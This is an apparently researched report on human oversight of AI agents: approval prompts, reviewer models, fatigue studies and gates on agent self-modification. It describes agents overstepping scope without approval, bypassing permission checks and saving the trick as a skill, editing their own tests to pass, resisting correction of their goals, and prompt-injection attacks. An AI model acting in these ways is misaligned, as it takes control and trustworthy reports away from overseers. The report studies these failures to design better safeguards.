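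*AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, warns that agents can stall indefinitely if approval requests have no time limit. It recommends passing an unanswered request to a second reviewer or using a safe default. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for systems of many agents, also gives each request a deadline, and a policy defines the default. Neither recommendation determines which default is safe, because that depends on the request.

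When nobody is available to approve a switch that would expand an agent's authority, refusing it is usually safest, provided the agent can do useful work in its current mode and delay does little harm. A coding agent that asks to leave plan mode at midnight can keep planning until morning. If silence counted as consent, an agent could gain authority by asking when nobody was there, and dozens of pending actions could go ahead at once because one reviewer was away.

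When the software can't ask anyone for approval, it can refuse a single action or end the whole job. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an early account of the feature, describes Claude Code ending the process once the reviewer model reached its limit on blocks. Claude Code now skips the blocked action instead. Ending the job is safer if an attacker has taken control of the agent, but continuing is better if the reviewer model is wrong or if stopping would leave work half finished.

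A second approver is most useful when neither refusing nor proceeding is safe and someone else has both the right to approve and enough knowledge to judge. The request should also stay open to the first person. In the deadline example, suppose a second approver replies as quickly as the first but makes decisions worth only 8 units more than the agent's. If the agent withdraws the request from the first person after 4 minutes and sends it to the second, waiting isn't worthwhile because it gains 0.8 units a minute and loses 1.2. If both can answer, waiting gains 2 units a minute and the agent should continue for another 4 minutes.

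Moving to a restricted mode makes sense when the unanswered question casts doubt on the authority the agent already has. Suppose an agent acting alone finds two conflicting instructions about which customer records to keep. If it only refused one deletion, it could still make the same mistake elsewhere. It would be safer to stop editing records and prepare its changes as a draft. *CAGE-1* (2026), a framework for evaluating companies' agents, lists narrowing the action as an acceptable response when authority is absent or sources conflict. Before switching, the agent should reach a safe stopping point, since a sudden restriction can also cause harm.

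An agent can safely proceed without approval when a mistake would be small and easy to correct. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) lets an agent ask a short question and state what it will do if nobody answers in time. In one example, a customer with two active orders asks to cancel one without saying which. Cancelling one by default is safe only if the shop can reinstate it. If an order is about to ship, the agent should choose a default that keeps both options open, such as holding both orders.

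An agent should also confirm that nobody is available before it proceeds without approval. In *Proceed Without Asking*, Claude Code user Milco describes finding an instruction in the software that told the agent the user wasn't watching and couldn't answer questions. The agent was to go ahead with reversible actions that followed from the request, and to stop only for destructive actions or real changes of scope. Milco was watching, and complained that the agent kept going in directions nobody had approved. Milco's replacement instruction says that "reversibility confers no mandate". This is one user's account, and the original instruction appeared only in some configurations. But the objection is sound when someone is present, because asking takes seconds and undoing an hour of unwanted work takes much longer.

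Doing nothing is sometimes more dangerous than acting. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says its models should never treat an unhelpful response as automatically safe, and refusing a switch because the approval request timed out isn't automatically safe either. Suppose an agent is 90% sure that a fault is sending duplicate refunds, which would lose 50 units a minute, so waiting loses 45 units a minute on average. If pausing all refunds would lose only 5 units a minute by delaying honest customers, the agent should pause them at once and then ask for approval.

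The choice is harder if the only remedy is irreversible. Suppose the agent can stop the loss only by deleting the refund queue, which would destroy 10,000 units of value if there were no fault. Deleting it loses 1,000 units on average. Waiting loses 450 units if a person will answer in ten minutes, so the agent should wait. If nobody will answer for eight hours, waiting loses 21,600 units and deletion does less harm.

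That conclusion holds only if the agent's confidence is justified. If the real chance of a fault is 20%, eight hours of waiting loses 4,800 units and deletion loses 8,000, so an overconfident agent would delete the queue when it should have waited. People should decide in advance which emergency actions an agent may take without approval, and give it a way to pause the refunds so that it never has to delete the queue.

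## What approval catches and what it costs

Requiring approval makes an agent safer only if people refuse its dangerous requests. Most of the evidence on how often they refuse is from 2026 and concerns single actions, such as running a command or sending a file.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

To compare its reviewer model with people, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment and answer Claude Code's permission prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not what it measured.

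They refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The reviewer model blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer model blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Reviewer model allowed | 6 | 110 |

Together they would have caught 943 commands, or 89.6%, so the testers would have added almost nothing to the model's review.

The testers had nothing at stake because the code wasn't theirs, and some may have reasoned that a destructive command can't do much harm in a test environment. Developers might read more carefully when their own database is at risk. Anthropic was also testing its own product. It doesn't report how many harmless requests the testers or the model refused in this study, which matters because a reviewer could catch every dangerous command by refusing everything.

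Anthropic's earlier tests suggest that the model doesn't get its high score that way. It wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 actions from employees' real sessions. But it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorized, and with so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Some of the 52 cases were included because an employee had refused the action, so the set can't be used to tell whether the model does better than people. Anthropic conceded that for someone who reviews every action carefully, auto mode is "arguably a regression".

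People also miss danger when they rely on an agent's work without being asked to approve its actions. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people did tasks such as choosing a job candidate with help from an agent that an attacker had secretly manipulated. Only 8.6% noticed anything wrong. This figure doesn't measure how often people catch danger in approval prompts.

### How much of this is fatigue

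Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw one such command, so these figures compare different people. People who click quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts.

Testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands they saw early on, so fatigue explains only a small part of the problem even if it caused the whole decline. By these figures, removing enough prompts to keep everyone fresh would raise detection to about 17%.

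Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who judges the first 25 requests perfectly and then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further request. When the agent referred every action, the reviewer let through 57% of the dangerous ones. The best policy referred 64% of actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Turan assumed the fatigue curve and called for a human study to measure it. Anthropic's results support the decline but not the perfect start, and a reviewer who starts at 17% reliability has much less to lose from fatigue.

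Reviewers also approve more often as the months pass. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests, or proposed code changes, from AI agents in 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments per review fell by 22% between the first tenth of reviews and the last. Approval of pull requests written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything.

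The reviewers may have been paying less attention, or the agents may have been writing better code that needed fewer comments. The study did not measure code quality. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up on the same data, found that the remaining comments were about as specific and as likely to request a change as before. This weakens the case for reviewer fatigue but doesn't rule it out.

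In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, but 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. Anthropic's testers approved most of the clearly dangerous commands they saw, so developers either take more care with their own work or overestimate how careful they are.

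### What a 97% approval rate can show

Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests to take a single action. Giri and Raina (2026) report in *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, asked permission before 15.8% of its actions in one week of command-line sessions, and that users approved 97.1% of those requests.

The high approval rate doesn't show whether users review requests carefully. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of all requests, while someone who refuses 3% at random approves 97% and catches only about 3% of the dangerous ones. Anthropic suggests that the high rate means many users approve by reflex, but the tester study is better evidence because it used commands known to be dangerous.

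In a trial inside Amazon, Kiro's reviewer model let about 97% of the actions it checked go ahead without asking anyone, sent about 2% to the user and blocked under 1%. Kiro's users approve about the same share. Giri and Raina don't report how many dangerous actions the users or the model missed, so readers can't tell from these figures which judges better.

### Comparing whole modes

Anthropic also looked for harm in real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, using only accounts that allow this use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions under manual approval and 2.4% in auto mode. Manual approval also had the higher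 rate at every other level of severity.

These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the monitoring flagged auto-mode sessions more than 2.6 times as often as manual ones, serious harm would be more common per session in auto mode. Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rates.

Users also choose their mode according to the work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks each action by hand when a session touches production infrastructure. If many users do this, sessions under manual approval would contain more of the dangerous work, making manual approval look worse than it is.

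The 6.3% also may not measure what people approved, because a harmful command in a manual session could have run without a prompt under a broad saved rule. Nearly half of active command-line users have such rules.

A controlled test of modes avoids these problems, though it covers only one kind of danger. It showed that the benefit of an approval check depends on the model being supervised. In July 2026, Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 attacks, ten times each, in which text that an agent reads tells it to do something harmful. No attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded with permission checks bypassed, so the models themselves resisted nearly all the attacks, leaving auto mode little to prevent. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 19% of attempts succeeded with full access and 6% with automatic review.

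### Time and output

Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. According to Vorwerck, Claude Code also works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default.

If the whole 25% increase came from time saved on approvals, people would have been spending a fifth of their working time on them. That is probably an overestimate, because teams that adopt a new feature early may have been increasing their output anyway, and developers can split the same work into more pull requests. Anthropic doesn't say whether the extra pull requests were as good or as large as the earlier ones.

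Fewer prompts don't always save time, because people may need to write rules first. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Those who approved every action spent an average of 142 seconds on approvals. Those who first wrote standing rules saw 40% fewer prompts and spent an average of 129 seconds, including the time to write the rules. The 13-second difference could be due to chance. Over a longer period the rules might save more time, since people would write them only once.

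### Prompts that explain more

How often people catch problems also depends on what the prompt shows. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) studied requests that can look harmless on their own. In their main example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file that it has filled with raw invoice data. The recipient and the tool are allowed, so nothing in the prompt reveals the problem.

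They asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt shows | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
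| The same facts, organized around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance, since only 20 people used each kind of prompt.

Even with the short description, the volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests, a far higher rate than Anthropic's testers. But judging requests was the volunteers' only task, and half of the requests were unsafe. A developer sees mostly harmless requests while trying to finish something else, so the same prompts would probably catch a smaller share of unsafe requests.

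The better prompts also take longer. If one request in a thousand is unsafe, replacing the short description with the last kind of prompt catches one more unsafe request in about every 3,200 requests. People would spend about 15 extra hours on those 3,200 requests and refuse nearly 200 more harmless ones. That may be too much for ordinary commands. For a prompt that appears ten times a week, such as a request to change mode, the extra time is under three minutes a week.

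A prompt about a mode change can't list consequences in the same way, however, because the agent hasn't yet chosen its actions. The prompt could show what the agent will no longer have to ask about and which systems it can reach. Nobody has measured how much that would help.

### Do rare approvals get more attention?

Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that they examine plans more closely than single actions. If so, designers could get better decisions by asking for approval less often and at more important moments, such as a change of mode.

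The rejection rate is weak support for this, since users may reject a plan simply because they think it is bad. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers who use coding agents revise plans with the agent to steer it before it starts work. Developers often reject a plan as part of designing the software, whereas a request to run a test gives them little to redesign.

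Rejecting a plan for its style also doesn't remove a dangerous step. If users reject 39% of plans regardless of how dangerous they are, the agent needs an average of 1.6 attempts to get one approved, and a dangerous step that nobody noticed can remain in the plan through every attempt.

Even reading the plan carefully may not protect the user, because the agent can depart from it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites evidence that experienced developers treat a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do.

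Yan's experiment is a more direct test of whether fewer prompts lead to better decisions. It had 113 participants, none of them software professionals. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants used one of three systems:

| System | Prompts per person | Share of the seven kinds of overreach approved when asked | Share carried out in total |
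|---|---|---|---|
| The person decides every action | 18.0 | 40.3% | 40.3% |
| A model allows some actions, and the person decides the rest | 10.0 | 46.1% | 46.1% |
| The person writes standing rules first | 10.9 | 66.8% | 60.4% |

People who saw fewer prompts did not refuse more of the overreaching actions. The test was too short to show much about fatigue, since even the longest version had only 18 prompts. The participants also had no real money or messages at risk, and some of the extra actions, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, were arguably helpful.

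Using the third system is most like choosing an operating mode, because one decision covers many later actions. For each of four kinds of action, including spending money and deleting things, participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and "allow" for only 10. But when the agent asked, they usually agreed. They approved 24 of the 56 requests for actions that they had said before the task the agent should never take.

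The 66.8% excludes actions that participants had ruled out in advance with "never", which makes their approvals look more frequent. The total in the last column includes those actions and is still the highest, so the exclusion doesn't explain the whole difference. Yan can't say why people with standing rules approved more. They may have felt that the rules already protected them.

No published study appears to have tested approval of mode switches. A study could have an agent request more authority at a good moment, such as before a long series of routine edits, and at a bad one, such as just before a migration on a live database. The researchers would vary how often the agent asks and what the prompt shows, then count how many requests of each kind people refuse. Until someone runs such a study, it is only a reasonable guess that people take rare decisions about modes more seriously than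 frequent decisions about commands.

### How prompts push users towards no checks

Approval prompts catch nothing in sessions where the user has turned them off. As noted earlier, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode. Anthropic also reports that 62% of users have at some point used that mode or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. In Kiro, 13.4% of sessions started with every tool trusted. Giri and Raina write that many users turned this setting on after repeated prompts interrupted their work.

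Suppose an approval prompt catches 17% of dangerous commands when it is shown, but users bypass it in 25% of sessions. If dangerous commands are equally common in all sessions, the prompt catches about 13% of them overall. A more demanding prompt might catch 30%, but if it annoys users so much that they bypass it in 60% of sessions, overall detection falls to 12%. A designer who looked only at sessions with prompts would think detection had nearly doubled.

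Turning off approval prompts has contributed to accidents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and in 80 of them the user had let the agent act without approval. In 31 reports, a prompt had appeared but didn't make the effect on the files clear. The sample includes only reported failures, so it doesn't show how risky it is to work with or without prompts.

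Besides annoyance, another reason to turn prompts off is working in an isolated environment, where a mistake does little damage. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82% of respondents said they were more willing to grant permission in such an environment. Some of the sessions that bypass checks probably run in isolated environments, but neither Anthropic nor Kiro separates these from sessions with access to valuable data.

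Users may also change how they supervise as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new Claude Code users ran about 20% of their sessions without any manual approval, compared with over 40% for people who had reached 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in. But the figures don't follow the same people over time, and those who dislike giving an agent this much freedom may have stopped using it before their 750th session.

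Interrupting is also a poor substitute for approval when an action is irreversible, because the user may step in too late. Many interruptions are unrelated to danger. In Anthropic's sample, users most often interrupted to give the agent missing context or correct it (32%), and next most often because it was slow, stuck or excessive (17%).

Designers can make users less tempted to bypass all checks by offering a mode between constant prompts and no checks. Both companies now offer such a mode, using a reviewer model. Requiring confirmation to enter it could undo the benefit if bypass mode were still easier to reach, so bypass mode should have the more demanding prompt. Neither company has reported whether fewer sessions have skipped all checks since it introduced its reviewer model.

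## Testing and approving changes to an agent's own design

When a developer switches an agent from asking for approval to acting alone, the model, memory and tools stay the same, so the developer can judge the switch partly by how the agent behaved while it was asking. This evidence is weaker after a change to the agent's architecture, because it comes from the old version. The changed agent may act differently in every mode, and it may also propose and judge later changes differently.

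*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two coding agents that find the same way around a permission check. One uses it once without saving it, while the other stores it as a reusable skill, gets a high score for the task and uses the skill again in later work. A model trained on that work may learn the same shortcut. Neither agent changes its mode, and someone looking only at task scores would think the second agent had improved.

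### When an agent can safely change itself

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, studied an idealized agent that can rewrite itself at any time. At each step it picks an action and also picks the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that it will use at the next step. They found that the danger depends on how the agent evaluates the future:

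| Type of agent | Goal it uses to judge the future | Policy it expects to follow after a change | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goal it will have after the change | Either | Gives itself a goal that is always satisfied |
| Ignorant | Its current goal | The old one | Doesn't care whether it changes, so it may damage itself by accident |
| Realistic | Its current goal | The new one | Makes only harmless changes |

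In one example, an agent that plays chess through a text interface finds a bug that lets it replace its goal with one that always gives the maximum score. A hedonistic agent replaces its goal. A realistic agent predicts that its future self would no longer try to win, which is bad by its current goal, so it keeps that goal.

Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent starts with the best possible policy, every policy it later adopts serves the original goal equally well in the situations it actually reaches. A worse policy would lower the expected total utility, so an agent that always maximizes that total would never adopt one. The proof assumes that the agent always finds the best choice, that it knows what each modification will do, and that neither its goal nor its beliefs about the world depend on the modifications.

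That last assumption rules out a penalty for self-modification. Everitt and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a penalty on every modification would also discourage useful ones, such as switching to faster code that behaves the same way. Writing a goal that exempts only the useful modifications could be hard.

The changes are harmless only as judged by the agent's original goal. If the designers made a mistake in that goal, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. It may also remove its own ability to explore or to learn a better goal, since exploring and learning can both lower the expected total. The theorem also doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the chess program to make it report wins.

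### How a small error can grow

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, kept most of this model but dropped the assumption that the agent always finds the best choice. Their agent may make a choice worth up to ε (epsilon) less than the best one. It earns between 0 and 1 at each step, and γ is again a discount factor that makes later earnings count for less. By step t, self-modification can reduce the agent's expected future total by as much as

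min(ε / γᵗ⁻¹, 1 / (1 − γ))

The second term is the most the agent could earn from any step onwards. With γ at 0.9 and ε at 0.01, that maximum is 10 units, and the possible loss grows as follows:

| Step | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 23 | 0.10 |
| 45 | 1.03 |
| 67 | 10 (everything) |

The loss can grow because the agent discounts the future. At step 1, it values a unit at step 67 at about a thousandth of a unit. Losing all 10 units from then on therefore counts as a loss of about 0.01, which is within the agent's margin of error, so it may adopt a policy at the start that becomes useless later. An agent that can't modify itself chooses again at every step and stays within 0.01 of the best choice each time.

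This is a worst case, though Tětek and colleagues show that an agent can come close to it. The loss also matters only to people who care about later steps more than the agent does, perhaps because they introduced the discount just to make planning manageable. A more patient agent cannot decline as quickly. With γ at 0.99, the possible loss takes 918 steps to reach the maximum.

Other kinds of error don't grow in this way. If the agent always finds the choice it judges best but has a slightly wrong goal, slightly wrong beliefs or the wrong discount factor, self-modification doesn't increase the worst-case loss. This is because the agent never adopts a policy it judges to be worse, and its judgments are nearly right. For example, if the value its goal assigns to each step is off by at most 0.01, the loss is at most 0.2 of the 10 units, however long the agent runs.

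The two results differ because Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent chooses perfectly. Setting ε to zero in the later theorem gives the earlier one. Both assume that the agent can make any modification at any time, and neither includes people who can approve or reverse the changes.

In this model, an immediate penalty greater than ε for every self-modification could prevent the decline, because an agent whose choices were always within ε of the best would never modify itself. But it would also never repair itself, because becoming a perfect optimizer would gain it at most ε. Real agents make imperfect choices, so the case for leaving these decisions to the agent is weak. An outside check can block harmful changes and still let useful ones through.

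### Acceptance by proof

The strictest check accepts a change only if there is a proof that it helps. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code under this rule. The program starts with an ordinary problem-solving routine and another that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe the computer, the program itself, the rewards and what is known about its environment.

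The machine rewrites its code once it has proved that doing so now gives a higher expected total than leaving the code alone. Leaving the code alone includes searching for a better rewrite, so the proof already accounts for the value of waiting. The machine can even replace its proof searcher if the old one first proves that the replacement is useful.

Under this rule, the machine forgoes every improvement it can't prove. Some true statements can't be proved from a given set of axioms, and others have proofs that take too long to find. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) points to a more practical difficulty: complex learning systems are hard to model precisely enough to prove anything about them.

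Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no fully automatic check, or gate, that always reaches a decision can accept every real improvement and nothing else. Their proof constructs a candidate program that runs the gate on itself, then answers its task wrongly if the gate accepts it and correctly if the gate rejects it. The gate is therefore wrong in both cases. A gate that requires proof of improvement never accepts a change that isn't an improvement, but it misses infinitely many real ones.

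Adding randomness to the gate doesn't help. Hiding the gate's code makes it harder for an agent to build the troublesome candidate, but that candidate still exists. The theorem doesn't cover a gate that consults a person, though the person may still judge incorrectly.

### Acceptance by test

A gate can avoid this problem by setting a time limit for each test and considering a fixed number of candidates. Moser and colleagues show that such a gate can find an improvement whenever a candidate scores higher within the time limit. However, the timed score can rise while the agent gets worse.

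In a ten-task example from Moser and colleagues, the agent at first solves every task, but too slowly to get credit for any. Each update makes the agent fast enough to get credit for one task but leaves it unable to solve another, which it had been solving too slowly to count. After five updates, the timed score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the agent can solve has fallen from 10 to 5. Each update raised the timed score, so the gate was correct by its own measure to accept it. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss.

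Testing lets agents adopt changes even when nobody can prove that they will help. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own code and uses benchmark results to guide its search for better versions, raised its score on part of a coding benchmark from 20% to 50%.

A useless change can also pass a test by luck. If each test has a 5% chance of accepting a useless change, an agent that proposes forty such changes has an 87% chance of getting at least one accepted. Wu and colleagues therefore set a limit, δ (delta), on the chance of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement. One of their schedules allows the kth test an error rate of δ / [k(k + 1)]. With δ at 5%, the allowed error rate is 2.5% for the first test, 0.8% for the second and 0.05% for the tenth. These rates never add up to more than 5%, however many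 tests there are.

It becomes harder for the agent to improve as the tests become stricter. In one calculation, a test with up to 512 observations had a 29% chance of accepting a modest improvement when the permitted error rate was 5%. At the lower error rate permitted for the tenth test, the chance of accepting the improvement was only 5%.

Wu and colleagues tried the method on software that adjusted the settings of a numerical calculation. They ran it 2,000 times with forty rounds of proposals each:

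| Gate | Runs that accepted a change that didn't help | Final success rate | Comparisons per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick screening only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Screening, then a 5% test for each change | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Screening, then tests that share a 5% limit | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |

The careful tests needed eight to nine times as many comparisons for a gain of about 2 percentage points. The shared limit gave a guarantee that covered the whole sequence of changes, but it did no better here than a separate 5% test for each change. When Wu and colleagues required more accurate calculations, even quick screening accepted no useless changes. Careful testing is therefore worth more when proposals are often harmful and mistakes are hard to reverse.

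### The Self-Healing Harness

A test can show that a change fixes one problem without showing what else it breaks. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with language-model agents. The agents could write new rules for themselves, such as how to use a particular tool, while the underlying model stayed fixed.

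The Harness, software outside the agent, scores the agent's work after each turn. If the scores stop improving or fall, it posts a notice in a shared workspace. The agent can read the notice, examine what went wrong and write a rule to prevent it. The rule takes effect provisionally, and the Harness then keeps or removes it.

Where possible, the Harness replays up to three past failures and up to two protected cases, which are sessions where the agent had scored well on some measures. Scores run from 0 to 1. To pass, the rule must raise the relevant score by at least 0.05 on at least one failure, and no score in any replayed case may fall by 0.05 or more.

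Tayebati and colleagues ran agents with and without the Harness on three families of benchmarks, using four models. The agents proposed 2,306 rules, and the Harness kept 1,244. These are the decisions it made by replay:

| Result of the replay | Rules | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed the failure without damaging other cases | 420 | Keep |
| Fixed the failure but damaged protected behaviour | 211 | Reject |
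| Did not fix the failure | 172 | Reject |

Of the 383 rejected rules, 211 (55%) would have damaged something that worked. A gate that tested rules only against the original failure would have kept 631 rules, and those 211 would have made up a third of them.

That proportion is approximate. The agents' behaviour varies from run to run, and Tayebati and colleagues didn't repeat the replays to check that the verdicts were stable, so some of the 211 rules may have been harmless. Two protected cases are also a small sample, so some of the 420 rules probably damaged behaviour that the Harness didn't replay.

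When replay was impossible, the Harness checked whether the failure became less common over the next three sessions. This test has no protected cases, so it can't detect damage elsewhere. Replay was never available on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and the Harness rejected no rules there. The provisional rule is also active during the trial, so it could cause an irreversible mistake before the Harness rejects it.

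The average task score was higher with the Harness in all 16 comparisons, but the difference was statistically clear in only two. In the larger of those two tests, the score rose from 0.701 to 0.723. Total spending was 1.72 times as high, and runs took roughly 1.7 to 7 times as long, mainly because the agent had to wait for its work to be scored. The experiment shows that agents often propose damaging rules, but it does not show how much the gate improved their performance, because there was no comparison with an agent that kept every rule it wrote.

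### When approved changes add up

Even if every rule passes its own test, the rules together may do harm. Tayebati and colleagues tracked how the benefit of the Harness changed during five of the runs. In one, GPT-5.6 Luna worked through a series of app-based tasks. It scored 0.017 higher with the Harness than without it in the first quarter of the tasks, but 0.016 lower in the last quarter. Between those quarters, the average number of active rules grew from 13 to 70.

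The rules may have conflicted or competed for the model's attention. By the end, the model was reading 2.5 times as much text per turn as the agent without the Harness, up from 1.5 times.

This was the only clear decline among the five runs. GPT-5.6 Terra did the same tasks while its rules grew from 10 to 47, and it stayed ahead throughout. Even if the rules had no effect over time, the chance of at least one trend this strong in five runs would be about one in ten. The result is a reason to check for accumulated harm, but it doesn't show that such harm is typical.

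The Harness had a second check for this problem, which replayed stored cases with all active rules in force. It missed the decline for three likely reasons. It replayed only sessions that had once triggered a notice, it looked for drops of at least 0.05 in a single case, and a replay may not reproduce how the agent searches a large collection of rules during live work.

A designer could look for a small, widespread decline by regularly running a sample of new tasks with all the rules switched off. If the agent does better without them, the designer can remove rules in groups to find the cause. Stored memories may preserve some of the old behaviour after a rule is removed, so the designer should retest the agent after each removal. Limiting the number of active rules would also help, for a different reason than limiting how often an architecture may change.

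### Sending risky changes to a person

In *ANNEAL*, Hakim, Guo and colleagues (2026) use automatic tests for routine repairs to their agent and send other repairs to a person. The agent stores definitions of steps such as booking a hotel, including the conditions each step requires. When a step fails, a language model proposes a repair, such as adding a check for blocked payment cards.

The software gives each repair a score:

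0.40 × plausibility + 0.25 × consistency + 0.25 × usefulness − 0.10 × risk

It may also subtract a small penalty if the evaluation takes too long. Each part of the score runs from 0 to 1, so the highest possible total is 0.90. Two further checks can stop a repair that breaks an explicit rule or affects too much of the system. The score and the risk then determine the next step:

| Score | Risk of 0.6 or less | Risk above 0.6 |
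|---|---|---|
| Below 0.18 | Reject | Reject |
| 0.18 to 0.5 | Ask a person | Ask a person |
| 0.5 or more | Test in a sandbox | Ask a person |

The sandbox test normally runs up to eight trials, and the repair must succeed in at least 80% of them. For safety-critical work, Hakim and colleagues recommend asking a person whenever the risk is above 0.3 or the score is below 0.7.

If the software has to undo a repair, it raises the score threshold for automatic approval by 20%, from 0.5 to 0.6. The threshold then gradually returns to normal over 50 tasks, and more repairs go to a person during that time. In safety-critical work, the threshold would rise from 0.7 to 0.84, so only repairs with nearly perfect scores would avoid review. Raising the threshold makes sense if one bad repair suggests that the scoring is unreliable. But no repair had to be undone in the reported tests, so nobody knows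 whether the adjustment helps.

The rule for undoing repairs is also lenient. The software estimates a repair's reliability as (successes + 2) / (successes + failures + 3) and undoes the repair if the estimate falls below 0.3 over ten tasks. A repair that worked in only two of ten tasks would score 0.31 and stay in place.

Human review can delay correct repairs. In one experiment, an online shop changed the security token it required, causing six orders to fail. The agent proposed the correct repair each time, but the software referred all six proposals to a person because the repair affected authentication. No one approved them during the test, so none of the orders went through. With the safeguards off, the agent made the repair after the first failure and completed all six orders.

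The experiment doesn't show that the referrals were a mistake, since an attacker might also try to get an agent to change how it authenticates itself. But the person would have received essentially the same request six times, when one decision could have covered them all.

### No update may change its own approver

Gong and colleagues argue that the system that proposes a lasting change should not be able to approve it. They apply a stricter rule to changes in the tests or the approval process, which must be approved by someone whose authority the update cannot alter or replace. An agent may therefore suggest a better test, but neither the agent nor a reviewer installed by the same update can approve it.

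An agent that can edit its own tests could improve its results by making the tests easier. For example, deleting a failing test raises the pass rate without improving the code. The agent would then be judging a change by the standard that applies after the change.

*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes a gate that follows the rule. The agent can't edit the acceptance criteria, and a change must produce a verified improvement, not just a tie, to pass. The gate ignores the model's confidence in its own work, and passing outdated tests alone isn't enough. The paper's check of all 72 possible input combinations shows that the gate applies its criteria consistently, but not that the criteria measure the right thing.

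Criteria sometimes need to change to correct scoring errors. While developing the Harness, Tayebati and colleagues found that the models scoring the agents wrongly penalized them for using the Harness's own tools. The error affected 14% of sampled explanations and produced 31 false scores of zero. New guidance for the scoring models reduced these figures to 0.17% and one. The agents, whose scores were at stake, did not make the change themselves.

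*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends checking such a revision by having the old and new evaluators judge the same stored set of proposed changes, then comparing both with a protected reference. If the two evaluators disagree about 15 of 100 stored changes, a person can investigate those 15 to see which was right. Sampling the other 85 is also worthwhile, because both evaluators may make the same mistake. For the same reason, Gong and colleagues warn that using a different model as the reviewer doesn't guarantee independence.

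The Gödel machine can replace its own proof searcher, but only after finding a proof that justifies the change. A passed test is much weaker grounds for a change than a proof, so Wu and colleagues keep the evaluator, the test data and the record of the error budget where the agent can't change them. They also require a separate justification for any change to the evaluator.

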